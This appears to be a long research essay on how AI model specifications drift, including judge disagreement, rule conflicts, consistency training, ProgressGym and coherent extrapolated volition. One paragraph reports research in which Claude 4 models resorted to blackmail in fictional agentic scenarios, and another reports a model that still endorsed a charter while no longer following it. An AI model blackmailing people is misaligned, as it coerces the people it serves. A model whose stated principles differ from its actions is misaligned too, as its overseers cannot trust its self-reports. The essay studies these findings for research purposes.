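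A company can also change its rules to match the model. When training teaches a behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the document. Changing the document is sensible if the rule was a mistake, but it can also turn unintended drift into official policy. The model will then pass a compliance test without having changed.

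An amendment is at least visible if the company publishes it. The other three kinds of slippage can happen without any edit.

### Reading the same words differently

Even models from the same period interpret the same rule differently. He et al. adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution and had five open models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, the models' judgments were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about recognising equality and protection against discrimination, they were not unanimous in over 85%.

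Those numbers sound worse than they are, because one dissenter out of five is enough to count. Suppose each model independently departs from the usual reading 15% of the time. All five would then agree in only

*0.85⁵ + 0.15⁵ ≈ 44%*

of conversations, and at least one would disagree in the other 56%. Reaching 85% would take models that each depart from the usual reading about a third of the time, so the equality rule does seem to be unclear. Part of the trouble may be relevance. Most requests have nothing to do with equality, and one judging model may pass an answer that doesn't mention it while another fails it.

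A single model can also apply the same rule in two ways. He and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator during a deadly epidemic and gave it Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. GPT-4 locked a couple in the elevator to protect them. When told that some time had passed, it let them out because keeping them inside might do more harm.

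More detailed rules don't remove the problem. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three leading models the full Model Spec and asked them to check 5,000 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 found a possible breach in 48% of the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 37% and o3 in 36%. Two judges agreed about 72% of the time on average, but they would have agreed 52% of the time by chance. A standard measure called kappa corrects for this:

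*kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42*

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. One judge passed the answer because everything in it was true, while another failed it because leaving out two established theories made it inaccurate.

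The word "hateful" is similarly open to interpretation. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites research in which language models often disagreed markedly about whether the same content was hate speech, and concludes that they don't share a "single, stable notion" of it.

This research shows that the wording leaves room for readings to change over time, but it doesn't directly show that they do, because none of it compared judges from different periods. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that every OpenAI model they tested refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers consider this a breach of the Model Spec, which tells models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. They also note that a topic can move from apparent consensus to political dispute. A later judge might therefore treat vaccine safety as a contested question, even if the scientific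 evidence hadn't changed.

### One post and two judges

Suppose a developer keeps the same rule for decades: "Do not help write hateful content about a group of people." A user asks the chatbot to polish a post that reads, "Marriage is between a man and a woman, and the law should keep it that way." One judging model learned from text written in the 1990s, and another from text written in the 2020s.

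The 1990s judge would probably treat the post as ordinary politics. Most Americans opposed same-sex marriage then, so the judge would have seen the user's opinion in mainstream newspapers and in speeches by politicians of both parties. The 2020s judge would have seen many writers call that opinion prejudice and others defend it as a religious belief, so it would be more likely to call the post hateful. If it did, training would reward the chatbot for refusing, whereas the 1990s judge would have rewarded it for helping.

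Newer text doesn't always make the rule stricter. The older judge might flag a post that reads, "The queer students' society meets on Thursdays," because many people in the 1990s still used "queer" mainly as an insult, although activists had begun to reclaim it. The newer judge would probably see an ordinary announcement.

Now suppose the two judges assess 100 posts. The 1990s judge calls 10 of them hateful, the 2020s judge calls 30 hateful, and 8 posts are on both lists. The judges disagree about 2 + 22 = 24 posts. If a developer trains one chatbot to follow each judge perfectly, the compliance scores are:

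| | Scored by the 1990s judge | Scored by the 2020s judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot trained with the 1990s judge** | 100% | 76% |
| **Chatbot trained with the 2020s judge** | 76% | 100% |

If a developer replaced its judge between these releases but left the rule unchanged, it could report full compliance both times, even though the two chatbots would treat 24 posts differently. If the developer later scored the older chatbot with the newer judge, that chatbot would seem to have broken the rule all along.

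A narrower rule would reduce the gap. If the developer had defined hateful content as slurs, threats and calls for violence, both judges would probably allow the post about marriage. They could still disagree about which words are slurs.

Researchers could try a version of this test with the yearly-cutoff models built for finance. But the largest one Luo and colleagues cite has only 4 billion parameters, so it might judge poorly even if post-training introduced no modern norms.

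### Conflicts and gaps

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for weak points in specifications, starting with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs, with no caveats. Doing as the user asks would be helpful but would leave out the uncertainty that an honest answer would mention.

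The researchers gave the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. Over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 requests produced a significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 produced a wide split among most of them.

They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using the majority verdict of the three judges.

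| Requests | All five models complied | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The middle column is weak evidence of a faulty rule, because when five answers differ widely, one of them is likely to break even a clear rule. The last column is stronger evidence, because if five very different answers all fail, there may be no answer that satisfies every clause. Some requests, for example, had a legitimate research use but could also cause harm. Helping with them conflicted with the safety rules, and refusing conflicted with the instruction to assume good intentions.

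The size of this problem also depends on how the judges' verdicts are counted. On the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five failed 9.7% of the time by majority verdict and 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough for a failure. The researchers designed the requests to create conflicts, so neither figure measures how often conflicts arise in ordinary use.

When the rules leave a choice open, models follow other tendencies. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, Gemini emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. The differences between companies were less clear on social equity and justice.

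Some of these habits may come from pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the scenarios they acted on their own with software tools. The researchers think the models fell back on what they had learned about AI in pretraining, including from science fiction in which AI systems behave badly. Two findings support this. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AI improved its behaviour, though the stories weren't about blackmail.

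If political questions work the same way, a specification will do least to hold values steady on new issues. The developer won't have written examples about a controversy that began last month, so a new model's position may come from its most recent training text. This could matter more as specifications rely more on broad values, as OpenAI's has since October 2026. Such values cover more situations than detailed rules but leave more of each decision to the model.

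### Training that doesn't produce compliance

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested whether six OpenAI models follow the Model Spec, using 596 prompts that cover 225 of its clauses. GPT-5 Thinking scored each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median score was at least 6.

| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
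| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models generally do better, partly because the rules have changed since the older ones were trained. Even the best model failed about one prompt in nine, and most of the prompts were simple, everyday requests.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily other training data can override a written text. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns trading ships' crews to jobs. A fictional charter gives each job to a qualified crew that has had less work that year, whatever its price. A rival approach picks the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 example decisions in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the two approaches later conflicted, the model followed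 the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the cheapest crew was chosen in violation of the charter. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. When asked, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Two versions of a chatbot could likewise describe their principles the same way but act on them very differently, so asking a model about its rules is a poor test for drift.

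The 2% figure may exaggerate how fragile a real specification is. The other 98% of the examples didn't indicate which approach was right, so only the replacements settled the question. A company's training data would normally contain many examples that support its rules, though some will conflict with them because raters make mistakes and older models' answers follow older rules.

Models also often broke rules that the charter documents covered but the example decisions did not. When the example decisions illustrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, training on the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone applying them. A developer that adds a sentence to its specification may therefore see little change until it also adds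 examples.

These results seem to contradict Anthropic's finding that the benefits of constitutional training last. Baines and colleagues also cite OpenAI research by Korbak and others, in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during later reasoning training. One possible explanation is that the later training in Anthropic's experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced the constitution. A written specification seems to hold values steady best when the rest of training supports the same values. Baines and colleagues used an artificial task and ran most experiments only once, and they expect that leading companies have better methods.

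### What developers can add to the text

Several supplements could make a specification a better anchor, but each fixes only part of the process.

| Supplement | What it holds steady | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | the questions | the grader, and behaviour on other questions |
| Consistency training | equal treatment of opposing sides | where the middle lies |
| Worked cases | the verdict on each case | which new cases count as similar |
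| Frozen judging model | one period's reading of the rules | how well that reading fits new language and events |
| Published change log | the record of edits | changes outside the published text |

**Fixed tests.** Rerunning the same prompts on every release makes the results comparable. OpenAI's compliance test doesn't fully do this, because the company plans to change the prompts as the Model Spec changes. It could keep a permanent set of prompts and report their score separately. The test also has fewer than three prompts per clause, so it can't reliably detect a fall in compliance with a single rule. Even the overall fall from 89% for GPT-5 Thinking to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking is only about one standard error if the prompts are treated as independent samples.

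A test can also stay the same after the rule it measures has changed. OpenAI's political bias test penalises a model for presenting political opinions as its own, but the Model Spec now lets a model take a side when asked. If OpenAI kept the old test unchanged, a new model could score as more biased for following the new rule. The score would still be useful for measuring drift, because it would show that behaviour had changed, but it would no longer measure compliance.

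A developer can train a model to treat opposing sides alike instead of fixing its position. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching requests about paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a sweeping critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering a narrower critique of particular laws and movements.

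The researchers measured whether a model used equally favourable language for both sides and whether it gave both real help. The training rewarded both qualities, because a model that hedges about everything uses balanced language but gives useless answers, while one that argues whatever the user wants is helpful but one-sided each time. For the balance score, a judging model compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer, and the reward was highest for answers midway between them.

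Training on about 1,000 prompts raised a small Qwen model's balance score from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%, both higher than the scores of any leading model in the comparison. Its score on Anthropic's even-handedness test rose from 82% to 98%. The researchers used one model as the judge in training and another for the final scores, which makes it less likely that the Qwen model had only learned to score well with one judge. Written instructions were less effective. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's own instructions on even-handedness, the models' balance scores rose but their helpfulness scores fell by about as much.

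The method doesn't fix where the middle is. Suppose the left-leaning sample answer on some issue is at −4 and the right-leaning one is at +4, so the target is 0. If a newer model writes the samples for the next release and puts them at −4 and +6, the target moves to +1. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model inherits any slant in its samples, and that the midpoint isn't necessarily where most people agree. Keeping the old samples would keep the target at 0, but they might no longer represent either side. Someone also has to choose which subjects to pair, and the researchers' 50 pairs come mostly from American and other Western politics.

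The Model Spec includes short examples of good and bad answers, often to requests near the limit of what a rule allows. OpenAI compares a specification to a constitution, which needs rulings on particular cases as well as general principles. An example can fix the meaning of a word like "hateful" much better than a definition can, because a later reader can't easily reverse the judgment without contradicting the text.

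But readers still have to decide which new cases resemble the old one. The Model Spec tells models to help with a business plan for a tobacco company without adding moral objections. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues think the same reasoning covers the essay against vaccines, but OpenAI's models refused to write it. One could reply that a business plan makes no false claims about health. Examples with obvious answers, like those Mowshowitz criticised, would also do little to settle a dispute between judges.

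He and colleagues propose two other remedies from law: telling judging models how to interpret a rule, such as by reading it narrowly or following its purpose, and rewriting the rule until simulated readers with different approaches agree more often. Both made verdicts more consistent, although few of the reading instructions helped with the rule about desiring only humanity's benefit. But consistent verdicts today don't guarantee stable verdicts over time. If every judging model reflects the same current assumption, their verdicts will agree now but may all change together in the next generation.

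A developer can keep using one judging model for many years, which prevents the change of standard in the two-decade example. But a frozen judge like this also preserves the norms of its period, including the mistakes and fashions. A judge frozen in the 1990s would keep treating "queer" as a likely insult, and one frozen today might look just as dated in 2050.

A frozen judge may also become less accurate. *HateBench* (2025) found that existing hate speech detectors had trouble classifying hateful text from newer language models, which use a wider vocabulary. A judge can't recognise an insult invented after its training ended. If a developer trains successive models to satisfy the same judge, the models may learn to exploit its blind spots.

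It is safer to use the frozen judge for measurement, alongside an up-to-date one. When the two disagree about the same answer, the reading of the rule has changed rather than the chatbot. In the earlier example, comparing them would identify the 24 disputed posts, and people could then decide whether the newer reading was an improvement. The developer would have to keep a working copy of the old judge, which is difficult if it rents the model from a company that later withdraws it.

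OpenAI's public repository of Model Spec versions shows when the text changed, but not when the company replaced a judging model, revised its rater guidelines or altered its training examples. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should also describe how they make models follow their specifications and report how well the models do so. A log that named the judging model, rater guidelines and test questions behind each release would let outsiders tell whether a developer had changed a rule or begun to interpret an existing one differently.

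## Should a model's values change with the culture?

A model whose values never changed would keep its developer's mistakes, while one that followed public opinion would adopt both moral improvements and passing fashions. Writers on AI have proposed four approaches: a model could reflect present opinion, hold to fixed principles, stay out of contested questions, or learn how moral views improve and follow that process. The choice depends largely on whether anyone can tell progress from fashion while views are still changing.

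### Reflecting present opinion

Some researchers who compare models with opinion surveys treat a close match as the aim. Liu and colleagues argue that no model can match every country at once, and hypothesise that average human opinion is the "ideal goal". By that standard, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 matched American opinion about as closely as it should. It matched opinion too closely in some other rich countries and not closely enough in most countries, including Egypt and Myanmar.

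The main attraction of letting a model's values change with the culture is fairness. A company's staff have no special claim to settle moral questions for everyone who uses their chatbot, whereas a survey gives each respondent a say. The model would also keep up as people learn. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) gives the example of growing concern for the environment, which might require AI systems to give sustainability more weight.

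However, an average may not describe any of the groups it combines. If 20% of people support a policy in half of the world's countries and 80% do in the other half, a model that puts support at 50% is wrong by 30 points in every country. Majorities can also be badly wrong. A model matched to the views of free citizens in a slaveholding society might well have defended slavery.

### Holding to fixed principles

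A developer could instead choose a broad set of values, with rules for ranking them, and keep it fixed. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) explains that many scholars prefer this to building an AI that makes its own moral judgements, since nobody could guarantee that such an AI's values would match ours. Fixed principles are also predictable and don't get worse when a culture does. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, argue for AI that adapts, but they acknowledge that anchoring AI in past values could protect people from harmful shifts, such as the erosion of human rights.

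The obvious risk is choosing the wrong principles. Yudkowsky (2004) complained in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that people who proposed a few great moral principles for AI never asked what would happen if those principles were wrong. A short list also leaves things out. An AI whose only principle was to protect people from harm might take away their liberty.

The philosophers Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, make a similar argument against defining progress by any fixed list of norms. People have often been wrong about morality, and there is no reason to think the present generation has escaped the biases behind those errors. The argument holds even if there are objective moral truths, because nobody can be sure of knowing them all. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) goes further and treats morality as a way for people to coordinate, one that changes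 with a society's risks and constraints, so any fixed version would soon be out of date.

Defenders of fixed principles can reply that the principles should be very general. The American Declaration of Independence stated in 1776 that all men are created equal, although many of the men who signed it owned slaves. Abolitionists later used that principle against slavery. But a model trained on the signers' understanding of those words would have treated slavery as consistent with them, so a general principle doesn't by itself prevent the mistake.

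### Staying out of contested questions

A model that doesn't express its moral views does less damage if they are wrong. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that people should be free to develop their own views "without strict impositions from their personal AI assistants". They cite evidence that models do influence people's views. In one experiment, writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on policy. In another, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time when it had basic facts about its opponent.

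It is less clear how far a chatbot can change moral views. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) notes that moral judgements depend heavily on emotion, which might make people resist a machine's arguments. Tomašev and colleagues also cite a study in which short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. A model that avoided every disputed subject would not provide this benefit.

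The larger problem is deciding which questions are contested. Slavery was contested in the United States in 1850, so a reticent chatbot would have set out both sides and left the matter to the user, and its neutrality would have harmed enslaved people. OpenAI now treats slavery as a settled question, but it can do so because the culture settled it first. Developers who want a reticent model therefore still rely on present opinion to decide where it should be reticent.

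### Learning from the history of moral change

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose that AI should learn from history how moral views improve, an approach they call progress alignment. They worry that current training copies the blind spots of today's raters, and that chatbots then reinforce those blind spots in their users.

They treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of a system that acts repeatedly without seeing the full situation. The hidden part here is people's values. At each step, which covers a century, the AI asks questions, receives answers that partly reveal those values, and updates its own values.

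Qiu and colleagues used language models to stand in for people from past centuries, who can't be surveyed. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, then further trained two sizes of Llama 3 on each century's text, producing 18 models for nine centuries. They measured each model's values with 5,104 questions, which produced 19 scores, such as how much weight the model gives to loyalty. They then compared sets of scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets have the same proportions.

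The benchmark has three tasks:

- In PG-Follow, the AI receives each century's preferences in turn and earns points for matching that century's historical model.
- In PG-Predict, it receives the same information but earns more for matching later centuries.
- In PG-Coevolve, influence runs both ways. The researchers train the historical model on answers from the next century's model and then on the AI's answers. The score depends on how closely the result matches later centuries.

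The researchers score prediction by taking, for each century *m*, the AI's highest similarity to any century from *m* onwards, then adding up the results. Suppose the AI's similarities to three centuries, in chronological order, are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Its score is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8. If the similarities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the highest is 0.9 every time, and the score is 2.7.

Qiu and colleagues use a formula that rewards an AI for matching the values of later centuries, whatever those values were. This implies that later values are better, although the researchers describe their approach as neutral about the direction of progress.

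### Following or forecasting

Qiu and colleagues tested two kinds of algorithm. A lifelong algorithm trains the AI on each century's preferences as they arrive, starting either from the previous century's AI or from the original model. An extrapolative algorithm fits a line or curve to past preferences and trains the AI on the preferences it forecasts.

Suppose that +1 means people prefer one answer to a moral question and −1 means they prefer the other. The forecasts are:

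*straight line, one century ahead = 2 × current − previous*

*curve, two centuries ahead = 6 × current − 8 × previous + 3 × the one before*

The sign gives the predicted preference. The size sets how many copies of the example go into the training data, up to five.

| Last three centuries | Lifelong | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 (no change) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1, −1, +1 (a new change) | +1 | +3 | +11 |
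| −1, +1, +1 (a change that has lasted) | +1 | +1 | −5 |

These forecasts use the formula in the paper's theorem, though an equation in its main text would make each curve one degree simpler. With the theorem's formula, both methods exaggerate a new change, whether reform or fad. The curve also predicts that a change that has already lasted a century will reverse. Neither method takes into account why people changed their minds.

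The next table gives each algorithm's best scores with DPO, the training method that needs no separate reward model.

| Algorithm | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Straight line | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Curve | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Copying each century's preferences predicted later values slightly better than forecasting did. Forecasting with a curve scored highest on co-evolution, but lifelong training with a reward model came close, with a score of 38.65. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and "far from conclusive".

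The historical models are the weakest part of the experiment. They began as Llama 3, which had already learned modern views. When asked about God and the king, the 13th-century model replied that in many monarchies the king is "often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval subject. One sample document dated 1269 includes a modern transcriber's note. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflect historical values poorly and that nearly all the text is in English.

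They also point out that extrapolation can't produce a new moral concept, although new concepts seem to have driven much of past progress. Extrapolating from medieval opinion, for example, would not have produced the idea of universal human rights. They suggest that AI could instead help people reason about moral philosophy.

### Later work on changing values

Qiu, ProgressGym's lead author, later studied feedback between chatbots and their present-day users. Qiu and colleagues argue that giving each person a personalised model would split the echo chamber into many small ones rather than remove it.

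Tomašev and colleagues examine personalised assistants with a mathematical model. Each user's values move towards what current circumstances call for, at a rate *w*. They also move towards the assistant's picture of the user, with strength *a*, and the assistant updates that picture at a rate *l*. Leaving out random changes and the influence of friends, if circumstances change steadily, these rules imply that the user ends up behind by

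*lag = (1 + a / l) / w*

time steps. If *w* is 0.1 and the assistant has no influence, the lag is 10 steps. If *a* equals *l*, it doubles to 20, and if *a* is five times *l*, it rises to 60. An assistant that is faithful to who its user used to be can therefore slow that person's development. Tomašev and colleagues warn of "double stagnation" if society's norms depend on people who are all being slowed in this way.

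Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the assistant's pull on the user's values when the user has fallen behind. In a simulated sudden change, a fixed pull of 0.8 kept the user in obsolete values, while an adjustable one let the user leave them. But the assistant would have to know which values suit the new circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish adaptive change from harmful change, so their approach has much the same problem as ProgressGym.

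### Coherent extrapolated volition

Twenty years before ProgressGym, Yudkowsky proposed a way to allow for moral growth without assuming that later values are better. He gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what a person would want with better knowledge and clearer thinking.

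Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured together for longer. The AI would act only where these wishes agreed and would otherwise leave the options open. It would weigh wishes by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people held them, so a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60%. He wanted the process to reveal practices that seem normal to us, as slavery once did to others, but that we would come to regard as crimes.

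Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a reference site about AI, explains that predicting future opinion isn't enough because the AI would influence that opinion, and because people might damage their own minds and be content with the result. The proposal therefore looks for changes in values that would come from people learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding themselves better. This is an advantage over ProgressGym, which counts any movement towards the values of later centuries as progress.

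Nobody knows how to calculate such a volition. Arbital describes the task as far too hard for a first advanced AI and notes that even phrases like "know more" involve value judgements. The idea also risks paternalism. Yudkowsky himself warns people not to act on a friend's supposed deeper wishes unless the friend would readily agree. He thinks different rules apply to a superintelligence, but today's chatbots are much closer to a person helping a friend. For them, the idea is more useful as a way to examine a new moral view than as a reason to override users.

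### Telling progress from fashion

Few philosophers now believe that history reliably moves towards something better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Progress* describes an emerging consensus that progress is possible but local and uneven. Jamieson's *Is There Progress in Morality?* (2002) gives a qualified yes. *Bounded Morality* (2026) defines progress, in a way that suits computers, as doing better by a given moral objective with the same resources, but this definition leaves open which objective is right.

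To avoid judging a new view only by today's values, Buchanan and Powell ask whether people formed it under conditions that make good judgement likely, such as accurate information about consequences, a hearing for excluded groups and safeguards against predictable bias. Inequality is one source of bias, which they illustrate with Tocqueville's story of a French aristocrat, a loving grandmother, who casually approved of torturing and hanging villagers who had protested against taxes. Injustice can also produce false evidence that seems to justify it. If a society bars women from education, everyday experience will seem to confirm that women can't do intellectual work.

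Four possible signs that a change in values is progress are that it lasts, that reasons and evidence support it, that it survives among informed people who disagree, and that it fits wider principles. The abolition of slavery and the eugenics movement test how well these signs work. Eugenicists wanted to improve human heredity by controlling who had children. In the early 20th century, many scientists supported them, as did politicians on both left and right. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws.

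**Persistence** gives the right answers today, since abolition has lasted and most people now reject forced sterilisation, but it gave them late. In 1800, slavery had existed for thousands of years and the organised campaign against it for only a few decades. Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907, and some states were still sterilising people in the 1970s. A model that accepted only views that had lasted 50 years would have been slow to oppose slavery and could still have accepted eugenics.

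**Evidence** would have helped earlier. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Frederick Douglass described slavery from experience, and their books were themselves evidence against claims that Black people were intellectually inferior. Eugenicists had statistics and scientific prestige, but their studies often treated poverty and petty crime as signs of bad heredity. Even their arithmetic was against them. Suppose that a condition affects one person in 10,000 and requires two copies of a gene. The gene's frequency is then 1%, and most copies are in healthy carriers. If no affected person had children, the frequency after *n* generations would be

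*0.01 / (1 + 0.01n)*

It would take 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years, to halve. Geneticists published such calculations as early as 1917, but many of their colleagues continued to support eugenics.

**Survival among informed people who disagree** is easy to misjudge. Eugenics seemed to have broad agreement, with supporters across the political spectrum and an eight-to-one Supreme Court decision upholding forced sterilisation in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). But the people the laws targeted had little part in the debate. Even Carrie Buck's lawyer had close ties to the institution that wanted to sterilise her. Anyone applying Buchanan and Powell's conditions at the time would have had reason to doubt this consensus, and to discount one among slaveholders.

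**Fit with wider principles** is the easiest sign to manipulate. Slaveholders appealed to property rights and the Bible, just as abolitionists appealed to liberty and equality. In *Buck v. Bell*, the court defended sterilisation by comparing it to compulsory vaccination. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) applies a more demanding method to AI, in which people adjust their particular judgements, general principles and background theories until all three fit together. Under this method, a defender of sterilisation would have to reconcile it with genetics and with the conviction that the state shouldn't operate on healthy people against their will, though someone committed to eugenics could give up that conviction instead.

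Evidence and the inclusion of those affected therefore gave earlier warnings than persistence did, and they were harder to fake than a fit with principles. But two cases can't establish a general rule, and hindsight makes these two look easier than they were. The same tests are much harder to apply to an ongoing dispute, because people also disagree about which evidence is sound and whose exclusion matters.

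### The cost of each mistake

| Approach | If the culture improves | If the culture gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect present opinion | The model improves too | The model gets worse too |
| Hold to fixed principles | The model falls behind | The model resists, if its principles are sound |
| Stay out of contested questions | The model does little to help | The model does little harm but offers no resistance |
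| Learn how views improve | The model may help people see the reasons | The model resists only if it can recognise the decline |

Freezing a mistaken value is harmful because it removes some of the usual ways of correcting it. Societies change partly because new generations replace old ones, but a developer can give the same values to every successor model. The people harmed by the mistake may also have little influence over the developer. And if nobody has noticed the mistake, perhaps because almost everyone considers the practice normal, the model's stability will look like a success.

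A chatbot can spread a passing mistake faster and further than newspapers can. A thousand newspapers make different errors and can correct one another, but one chatbot may give the same bad advice to all of its users. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users persuades 2% of them of a harmful, fashionable belief, which they hold for three years. That is 6 million person-years of mistaken belief. If a mistake frozen into the chatbot's values instead stops 0.5% of users from changing their minds for 30 years, the total is 15 million. The frozen mistake lasts ten times as long, but its total is only two and a half times as large because it affects a quarter as many people.

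Such totals also leave out whether people can undo the harm. A view that is popular only for a time can do permanent damage. When opinion turned against eugenics, the people whom states had sterilised still couldn't have children.

Yudkowsky suggests requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. A chatbot that followed this rule would need stronger grounds to recommend a drastic new practice than to warn against it. In 1927, the rule would have favoured caution about sterilisation. But slaveholders could have used it against abolition, which was also a drastic change. The rule would have given the right answer on slavery only if the developer had counted the harm slavery was already doing as well as the risks of ending it.
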